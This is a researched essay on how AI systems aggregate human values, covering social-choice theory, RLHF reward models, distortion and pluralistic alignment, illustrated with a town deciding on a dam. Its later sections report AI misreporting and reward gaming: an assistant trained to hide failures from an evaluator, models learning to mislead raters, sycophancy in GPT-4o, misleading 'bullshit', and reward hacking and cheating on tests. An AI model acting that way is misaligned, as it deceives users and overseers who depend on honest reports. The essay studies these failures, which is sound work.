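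### Whose judgements count

The obvious starting point, the town's adult residents, excludes children, and about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks this may not matter much as long as their parents count, though young people hold different opinions on some questions, such as the treatment of gay and transgender people. Future generations have less protection than children. Studies usually find that people care less about the future than the present, so a system that follows only living people's judgements may use up resources that later people will need.

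If future people do count, a proxy has to answer on their behalf. Suppose the town has 20,000 residents, and another 60,000 people will live there during the dam's lifetime. If each person counts once, proxies cast three-quarters of the votes. In a decision about the future of humanity, proxies would cast nearly all the votes. Sophisticated AI systems would cause a similar problem if they had standing, because their owners could make any number of copies.

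A value model trained on old verdicts gives the dead influence, even if nobody decided that it should. One reason to count them is that people have wishes about what happens after they die, and the living usually respect these when they carry out wills and look after graves. The people buried in the valley, for example, presumably didn't want a reservoir on top of them. But the dead won't live with the consequences, and they can't reconsider in light of what people have learned since. A compromise is to treat their verdicts as evidence but not as votes. Today's residents might learn from a letter written in 1850 what it is like to lose a village, even if its writer has no say about the dam. Fitting one model to all the verdicts together doesn't make this distinction.

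Pooling verdicts also gives more influence to people who produce more of them. Baum describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to be obscene mainly from a vocal minority of Twitter users who kept talking to it. A nineteenth-century newspaper editor could similarly have too much influence on the verdict pooled from the town's archive, unless the designers counted each person only once.

Designers must also decide whether to include people with cruel or violent values, and whether to include animals. Excluding cruel or violent people requires defining who they are, and ideas of madness and criminality have changed greatly over time. Excluding animals could lead farm robots to continue the abuse of livestock, since the robots would learn only from the people who profit from it.

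Whatever the designers decide, other people may try to change the society from which the system learns. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Baum, warns that in extreme cases they could change it through fertility policy or genocide. A power company could use a milder method, such as housing 2,000 construction workers in the town just before the survey.

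### Finding out what people think

A system can learn a person's values by watching what she does or by asking her, and the two methods can give different answers. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy. Either car could be said to follow her true values.

The method can make an enormous difference. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of discount rates, which express how much less people care about a gain or loss for each year they have to wait for it. The estimates ranged from −6% to infinity. At a rate r, a loss of 100 in fifty years counts today as

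100 / (1 + r)^50

If the reservoir will do damage of 100 in fifty years, the town should count it as 8.7 today at a discount rate of 5%, as zero at an infinite rate, and as about 2,200 at −6%. The rates vary partly because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of the variation to the methods.

An alternative, proposed by Yudkowsky, is to work out what people would think after careful reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar thought hard about the harm of bringing people into existence and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Few people would hold that view before reflecting. Designers would also have to decide whether people should reflect alone or in groups, which can suffer from groupthink.

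The way judgements are measured also determines whether the system can learn how strongly people feel. A comparison shows only which of two plans someone prefers, but ratings can also show by how much if people use the scale in roughly the same way.

### Voting in a circle

Once the designers have everyone's judgements, they still need to combine them. Majority voting works well for two options but can fail with three. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and it can arise with only three residents.

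| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Dam | Levees | Nothing |
| Y | Levees | Nothing | Dam |
| Z | Nothing | Dam | Levees |

The dam beats the levees by two votes to one, the levees beat doing nothing by two to one, and doing nothing beats the dam by two to one. Each resident has a sensible ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the council first chooses between the levees and doing nothing, and puts the winner against the dam, it builds the dam. If it starts with the dam and the levees, it does nothing.

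The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this isn't just a fault of majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more judges, over three or more options, into one ranking for the group. He wanted a rule to meet five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always gives a complete ranking with no cycles.
- If every judge prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
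- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the judges order those two, and not on where they place a third.
- No one judge's preferences settle the result whatever the others think.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions. Designers can still meet four, and giving up the fifth sometimes does little harm. For example, if the only question is how high to build the levees, and everyone prefers heights closer to their own favourite, majority voting produces no cycles. It can still produce them for other combinations of rankings, but those don't occur in this case.

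Arrow's rules use only rankings. Eckersley thinks AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem because the theorem assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. A system that averages ratings, as Hibbard's weighted average does, makes that comparison. But some people hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything. One resident may believe that nobody should ever disturb a grave, and another that nobody should ever leave a neighbour at risk of drowning. Each would rate a violation as infinitely bad. If the scale is limited, the system can add up their ratings, but those ratings misrepresent what both residents believe.

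### When the majority's reasons and verdict conflict

People can also disagree about the reasons for a decision. Suppose three judges agree that the town should build the dam if and only if the dam would prevent deadly floods and moving the valley families for that purpose is fair.

| | Would it prevent deadly floods? | Is it fair to move the families? | Should the town build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
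| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgements on connected questions like these can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, treats all judges alike and treats every question the same way.

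A value model trained on overall verdicts would therefore learn that the town shouldn't build the dam. A system that combined the answers to each question separately would build it, although two of the three judges opposed it. Hibbard's design and RLHS both separate the questions, leaving the first to a world model. If the world model correctly predicts that the dam will prevent floods, this seems an improvement, since Judge 3 opposed the dam only because of a factual mistake. But if the prediction is wrong, the system builds a dam that won't prevent floods and overrules the only judge who was right about that.

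### An objective that stays uncertain

Even one person's moral beliefs can form a cycle. Eckersley draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about how to compare populations. If the very happy people in a small town become slightly happier, and a huge number of people whose lives are only just worth living join them, the result seems no worse. It seems no worse again if welfare then evens out, leaving everyone a little better off than the newcomers were. But every life in this vast town is barely worth living, and most people would say that the small, happy town was better.

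Learning from human choices doesn't remove the difficulty, because people's answers to a series of these comparisons will contain the same cycle. Because there is so little agreement on the matter, Eckersley considers it irresponsible to choose one of these beliefs to reject and build that choice into a powerful system. He argues that an AI system making high-stakes decisions should have an objective that stays uncertain.

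One way to do this is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley shows that a system must leave at least two pairs in any such cycle unranked, because if only one were unranked, the others would determine its order. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Any ranking of three options must contradict at least one comparison in a cycle of three, so the probabilities of contradicting each comparison add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. In a cycle of n + 1 comparisons, at least one must have a probability of 1/(n + 1) or more of being contradicted.

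This goes further than the uncertainty in Dewey's agent, which still gives each plan a single number and so always has a complete ranking. Eckersley's system might act only when one plan is more likely to be best by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

The proposal has drawbacks. The town has to do something, and waiting leaves it with its old flood defences. Asking people for help returns the question to those whose judgements conflict. Someone also has to set the margin. But the approach shows when a decision rests on a contested choice, which a single score doesn't show.

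### The voting rule inside RLHF

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that researchers working on value alignment often combine people's values without saying so. In RLHF, for example, the reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who judged it. The table shows a possible result when 60% of raters slightly prefer the dam and 40% strongly prefer the levees.

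| Plan | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Share who prefer it | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 1.0 | 0 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Levees | 0.9 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.94 |

If all the raters choose the plan they value more, the dam wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model gives it the higher score. The levees have a much higher mean value, but the data don't record how little the majority cares which plan is chosen.

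*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. In its example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the service for most customers but seriously harms the students who needed the money.

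Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an option to each of the others. With two options this is the same as majority voting, but with three it can give odd results. Suppose the raters also consider low levees, which the 60% value at 0.8 and the 40% at 0.5.

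| Plan | Preferred to the dam by | Preferred to the levees by | Preferred to the low levees by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Levees | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Low levees | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The levees now win, although nobody has changed their mind about the dam or the levees. This breaks Arrow's condition about third options. If the extra plan had been a slightly worse version of the dam, the dam's count would have risen to 80% and the levees' would have stayed at 40%. So whoever chooses which options the raters see has some control over the winner.

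Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the low levees to the better ones, the Borda count of the better levees would fall to 40%, and the dam would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF is vulnerable to such lying. Contractors paid by the hour may have little reason to lie, but residents whose homes are at stake would have a strong one.

The researchers contrast this with collecting numerical ratings and fitting a model by least squares, a standard statistical method. With enough data, that model would learn the mean value of each plan and choose the levees. But averaging ratings gives people a reason to exaggerate.

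In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues study reward models that score an option by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that the Bradley-Terry method, and a broad family of similar methods, can fail two conditions from voting theory. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option should score higher. The second is that if some choice of weights gives a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the model should produce that ranking. A few weights must fit many comparisons, and the best overall fit may get even a unanimous comparison wrong.

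The failure on unanimous preferences is hard to defend, but the other condition is more debatable. In the example with the low levees, the majority prefers the dam to both other plans, so a rule that met this condition would have to rank the dam first, even though the dam has the lowest mean value of the three.

### How much the average person can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio called distortion:

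distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

In the two-plan example, choosing the dam gives a distortion of 0.94 / 0.60, or about 1.57. A method's overall distortion is the highest distortion it can give for any population.

Gölz and colleagues assume that raters sometimes choose the option they value less. This helps because raters do so more often when they see little difference between the options, so their answers contain some information about how strongly they feel. Each rater chooses the dam with probability σ(β · (value of dam − value of levees)), where a higher β means fewer choices of the less valued option. If β is 5, the 60% who slightly prefer the dam choose it only 62% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer the levees choose them 99% of the time. Overall, the levees win about 62% of the comparisons. The dam wins most comparisons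 only if β is above about 16.

If each person makes a single comparison, any method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for some population. At a β of 10, average utility could be only a fifth of what was possible. For RLHF, the worst case is at least about β when β is large. In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. With this limit, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β, and if the two answers in each comparison aren't drawn independently, it may have no upper bound for a given β. The same results apply to DPO.

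An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does better. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. For the circle of votes between the dam, the levees and nothing, this would be a lottery that gives each option an equal chance. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion is about β/2 with or without the limit on training, the lowest that any method can guarantee from single comparisons.

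NLHF has the better worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't always give the better result. In the example with the low levees, if raters always chose the plan they valued more, NLHF would choose the dam, because it wins both its votes. RLHF would choose the levees, which have the higher mean value.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue in a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, that developers should use voting theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to combine it. The evidence for this is mostly mathematical. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both of their conditions, and there is a proven bound for NLHF. These results show that developers have better options than defaulting to the rule their training method already uses.

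The developers still have to decide what makes a rule good. Using distortion, for instance, makes the highest average utility the goal. If a plan raises utility by 0.1 for 95% of residents and lowers it by 1 for the other 5%, the average rises by 0.045, and a method that chose this plan would score well. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion for groups as well as for the whole population. That approach could protect the valley families, but only if someone has chosen them as one of the groups to protect.

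### Keeping a record of the disagreement

A system could keep a distribution of views instead of settling a disagreement during training. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each option a range of possible scores. They tested it on a dataset of comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The method detected where the two aims conflicted without information about which instruction each rater had followed.

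This also helped against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. Many of them work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. When the researchers made the reward model give more weight to the low end of each range, it preferred the harmful answers much less often. The same approach would count against a dam that some residents love and others hate. As with the curve in Hibbard's weighted average, someone has to decide how much extra weight the low scores get.

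*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes a more detailed way to represent individual raters. A model reads some of a person's past judgements and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. These descriptions kept more than 70% of the information in the judgements that helped predict the person's other answers. Groups formed from the descriptions also predicted people's judgements much better than the same number of demographic groups. A panel that matched the town's ages and incomes might therefore still miss the town's main moral divisions.

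Sorensen also found that the usual way of training language models to follow instructions makes them worse at reproducing the variety of people's views. He developed a different method, which uses more than 40 datasets and improves both instruction-following and variety.

Keeping a distribution of views suits a chatbot, which can explain two views on abortion and let the user choose. It only postpones the problem in the dam example, because the town must either build the dam or not. Designers also have to decide whose views belong in the distribution and whether to keep the hateful ones.

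### Asking which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) reject both averaging and voting in favour of Moral Graph Elicitation. Klingefjord (2024) explains in a talk of the same name that people's values depend on their circumstances and improve as they learn, so an average would produce a "fat middle of wisdom".

A chatbot based on GPT-4 first interviews each participant about how an AI system should answer a difficult question. If someone replies with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices the person has made and what they paid attention to. It then writes a "values card" listing what they paid attention to. For someone who values honesty, the card might list doubts about the evidence for a claim, or whether the listener could misunderstand it.

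Next, participants read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and decide whether that person became wiser. If most participants say yes, the team draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

The researchers choose the winning values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. If people judge value A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, then the support for A also counts towards C. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of recommendations.

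Five hundred Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation, tried the process. The three questions were about abortion, a child who won't do his homework, and the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The process also received better ratings than one based on Polis, a website where participants vote on each other's statements.

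The team hoped that values based on relevant experience would rank highest without anyone appointing experts. On abortion, women who had considered having one most often expressed the value "informed autonomy". As the researchers included more participants, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

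Other results are harder to interpret. Participants endorsed cards written for another of the three questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues think this suggests that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the cards appeal too broadly to resolve many disagreements. The stories are a bigger concern, because the team asked GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They also hadn't trained a model on the graph when they wrote the paper, so the ratings apply to the process and not to how an AI system would behave.

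The method still lets the majority decide what counts as wiser. It also assumes that most conflicts come from misunderstandings or different circumstances, or that some wiser value can resolve them. The researchers admit that it cannot resolve struggles in which one side must lose. The dispute over the dam may be one of these. Interviews could help the council and the tenants understand each other better, but they would still disagree about who gives up a home.

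### Simulating a public debate

Jan Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, addresses the more practical difficulty that the public can't debate every question of value that AI systems face. These systems already have to decide how to respond when someone asks about abortion, and he expects them to help decide which research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve. Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested recording groups of representative citizens as they discussed questions of value with help from AI, and training a language model to imitate these discussions. The model could then simulate a debate on each new question.

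Leike offered this as an idea for discussion. It could help because people's first answers to a survey are often poorly informed, and a debate lets them hear objections. But the simulation may produce agreement that real people wouldn't reach. If the simulated members agreed as closely as Pew's digital twins did, they would have little to debate. Designers could check for this by holding real assemblies on a sample of the questions and comparing the results.

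The designers would also decide who sits in the simulated assembly, what evidence its members see and how long they talk. In the dam case, the order in which the tenants and engineers spoke would matter a great deal. If the members still disagreed at the end, the designers would need a rule for combining their votes.

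## How learning from human feedback goes wrong

Even if the town agreed on whose judgements to count and how to combine them, a system trained on those judgements could still learn the wrong thing. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sorted the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise: the human feedback, the reward model, or the training of the system itself. They call a problem tractable if better practice could deal with it, and fundamental if only a method other than RLHF could. For example, companies often pay evaluators for each answer they rate, which encourages them to rush. A different pay scheme might fix that, but it wouldn't help an evaluator who can't tell whether a dam design is sound.

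### Evaluators who know too little

Many errors in feedback have ordinary causes. Evaluators get tired, share common misconceptions, and increasingly hand their work to chatbots, so the feedback no longer comes from people. Some may corrupt the data on purpose. Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce all of these errors but not eliminate them.

Other errors persist because the task is too hard. The survey cites an experiment by Saunders and others in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

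Honest mistakes like these can reverse a ranking. Suppose every evaluator would value new levees at 1 and restored wetlands upstream at 10, but the benefit of the wetlands is hard to see. Evaluators notice it in 40% of cases and rate the wetlands 0 in the rest. The levees then win 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model ranks them first. The evaluators all want the same thing, so a fairer voting rule wouldn't correct the mistake.

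People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and researchers call a model's tendency to give such answers sycophancy. Casper and colleagues reported that models were sycophantic before RLHF and that RLHF sometimes made this worse, though in 2023 they thought it unclear how much of the problem RLHF caused. If the town's engineer favours the dam and rates the adviser's reports, the adviser can raise its ratings by agreeing with him, even when he is wrong. If a model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones, the reward model may also learn to reward a confident tone itself.

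### Judging what nobody fully sees

In another experiment from the survey, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but they saw only flat images of its attempts. The hand learned to block their view of the object instead of reaching for it, because they couldn't tell the difference.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in such cases. They assume that the system sees everything, while the evaluator sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. Training then maximises an apparent value:

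apparent value of s = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Here s is what happened and o is what the evaluator saw of it. B(s′ | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to each possible course of events s′ after seeing o, and G(s′) is how good s′ would really be.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only its log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time and a success is worth 5. A failure that the log reports is worth −3, and one that the assistant hides is worth −4, because nobody knows to fix it. Not trying is worth 0.

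A log that doesn't mention the program could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If an evaluator thinks these are equally likely, they value the log at 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −2, which is higher than the value of a reported failure.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and reports any failure | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries, and hides any failure | 0.5 | 1.5 |
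| Does not try | 0 | −2.0 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide its failures. With these numbers, training stops favouring this only when the evaluator is more than 75% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues ran their version of the example on a computer, and the learned behaviour changed exactly where their theory predicted.

The paper calls this deceptive inflation, because the system makes its work look more valuable by increasing the evaluator's overestimate of it. Suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem. An evaluator who assumes the worst whenever the system reports nothing may push it into "overjustification", where it gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating its work. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly meeting proving how hard she has worked, which leaves no time to plan the next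 steps.

They prove that at least one of these faults must occur whenever the behaviour that scores highest under RLHF isn't truly best and the truly best behaviour doesn't score highest under RLHF. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Hibbard's modelled residents are in much the same position as the evaluator, because they tour only a short stretch of each future. A plan chosen for their ratings might keep harms out of their view, and might also spend part of the flood budget on an impressive visitors' centre along the route.

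Designers could try to correct for what the evaluator doesn't see by modelling the evaluator's beliefs. In four small tests, standard RLHF failed every time and the corrected version found the best behaviour in three. The correction requires someone to know what evaluators believe, which is difficult in a complicated world. Even with that knowledge, the ratings may not be enough to determine what the evaluator values. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant has arranged to hide errors. The ratings can therefore determine only an average value for the two cases, and a system could place an enormous value on hiding errors and still match every rating. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, as with the reversed values that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

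### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Evaluators can have all the information they need but too little time to use it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model with RLHF affects people's judgement in this situation, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The team trained models with about 7 billion parameters using ordinary RLHF methods and did nothing to encourage deception. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more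 for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

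People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first kind of reward, the readers did worse than chance. A developer who tracked only approval would have concluded that the models had improved.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after training, so the results weren't due to a few gullible people. The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

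When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at finding flaws other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training. A method's success at catching a model built to mislead may therefore be weak evidence that it would catch one that learned to do so in ordinary training.

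The experiment used small models and short time limits, and people gave only a verdict of right or wrong. The town's engineers could spend months on a dam proposal, but the proposal might run to thousands of pages, and readers in the experiment struggled with a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

### Pushing a learned score too far

Even if the evaluators make no systematic mistakes and the reward model has only small random errors, problems can arise when a system searches for the answer with the highest score, because that score is probably due in part to an error in the answer's favor. If true quality and random error are both normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected true quality only 1 point above average.

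In this simple case, an answer with a higher score is still better, but by less than it appears. Over-optimisation, which is worse, means pushing a learned score so far that it keeps rising while what it was meant to measure falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when this happens. The experiment needed far too many ratings to collect from people, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

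They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the language model's original and optimised behaviour. One method, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The gold scores followed a different curve for each:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

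R is the true gain over the original model. The constant α sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β sets how strongly it eventually does harm. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain changes as follows.

| Answers to choose from, n | d | True gain, R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

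Choosing the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers would therefore be about as good as choosing the highest-scoring of 4, and worse than choosing from 148. Gao and colleagues settled on this curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data both made over-optimisation less severe, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and the true gain of both peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. In these experiments, a penalty for moving far from the original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and it didn't raise the true gain available at a given distance from that behaviour. The team warned that other settings might give a different result.

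*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to DPO and similar methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences used as a substitute for the truth. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem, and correcting for the length of answers didn't either.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how much the training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the average true gain can't exceed

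σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons in the data, and K is the divergence the designers allow from the original behaviour. σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of them that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms in braces sets the limit. If K is much smaller than the logarithm, the designers are wasting information. If K is much larger, the extra divergence can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

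The limit rises slowly because of the logarithm. If p is a half and K is large, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%.

To test the rule, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm of M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true gain. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, that figure fell to about 95% or 96%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

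These studies all used AI models in place of human judges. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers they had already generated, rather than training a language model. Their theory assumes that the true values of different answers are unrelated, but two dam designs with the same weak foundations would probably both be bad. The curves are good evidence that over-optimisation happens and follows regular patterns, but the town can't use them to work out how many plans its adviser can safely compare.

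### What trained systems have done

Some of these faults have reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety concern, including for users' mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's post about the withdrawal.

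In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. RLHS addresses this weakness of foresight feedback. OpenAI promised to change its training methods and its instructions to the model, and to add safeguards for honesty. No outside researcher has confirmed OpenAI's explanation by experiment, but it fits the results of controlled studies.

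One such study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), used the same artificial shop and small Llama models as the work on RLHS, which several of the same researchers had developed. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. When Llama-3-8B had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF on immediate ratings and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, it made this claim in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards.

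The model hadn't simply become confused about the products. The researchers estimated what it took to be true from the probabilities it gave in a multiple-choice test, and compared these with what it told customers:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between estimated belief and claim|

The index runs from 0, when claims depend closely on beliefs, to 1, when the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would score near 0, because he must pay attention to the truth to always say the opposite of what he believes. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, while the share of answers receiving the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

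RLHF also increased the harm from statements that are literally true but misleading. Such a statement was associated with a loss in the customer's utility (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. These statements would be hard to catch with an honesty rule that checked each sentence separately. For example, an adviser could truthfully report that the dam has never failed a safety test without mentioning that nobody has tested it.

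Misleading language increased much less in settings other than the shop. An AI judge counted the misleading answers. Human raters barely agreed with one another about which answers were misleading, though the judge usually matched the majority.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores highly in a way its designers didn't intend. The circuit that worked as a radio is an early example. Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to reward hack in training had led models to misbehave in other ways too. If that holds generally, a system that learns to exploit a flaw in the value model could also behave badly in decisions where it hadn't learned to exploit that flaw.

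Cheating also makes a system's abilities harder to measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers exclude the tasks it cheated on. A town testing several dam advisers would also have to decide how to score cheating, and could apply that decision only to the cheating it noticed.

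A system's moral verdicts can also depend on who is asking. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) held 12,000 short conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each, the user mentioned having one of twenty professions and discussed ordinary work, without expressing any moral opinion. The model then rated how wrong an act was, from 0 to 100. The ten acts came from the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of moral rules, which he thought bind everyone.

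The user's profession affected the ratings of all ten acts in both models. GPT-4.1-mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36.2 points between professions, and its average rating for depriving someone of pleasure varied by 36.8. For some users, including judges and debt collectors, it rated breaking the law as worse than killing. Gemini's ratings for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly varied.

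Fourie and colleagues didn't test what caused these shifts, so RLHF isn't proven to be the cause. They also didn't include a condition without a profession, because in early trials the models guessed one anyway. Some variation may be reasonable, since a doctor and a soldier who ask about killing may have different situations in mind. But under a general aim, an eviction should be judged equally wrong whether the developer or the tenant asks about it, if the facts are the same.

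### What records and simulations can prevent

If the designers fit a value model to a fixed archive of historical moral judgements, the system in training can't influence the verdicts, so it can't gain by hiding its failures from the judges or persuading them that a wrong answer is right. Other people may still have misled the judges, who may also have seen very little of what happened. The protection also ends once the archive includes verdicts on the system's own decisions, or the system helps to choose which documents go into it.

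Over-optimisation can happen even without a living judge. The reward models in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues learned from fixed sets of comparisons, and optimisation still exploited their errors. As a system changes, it produces answers unlike those in the original data, where the reward model is least reliable. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually respond by collecting feedback on the new answers, but a fixed record can't provide that feedback. The town can't ask a dead historian about a floating dam, so it would have to ask living people, whom the system can influence.

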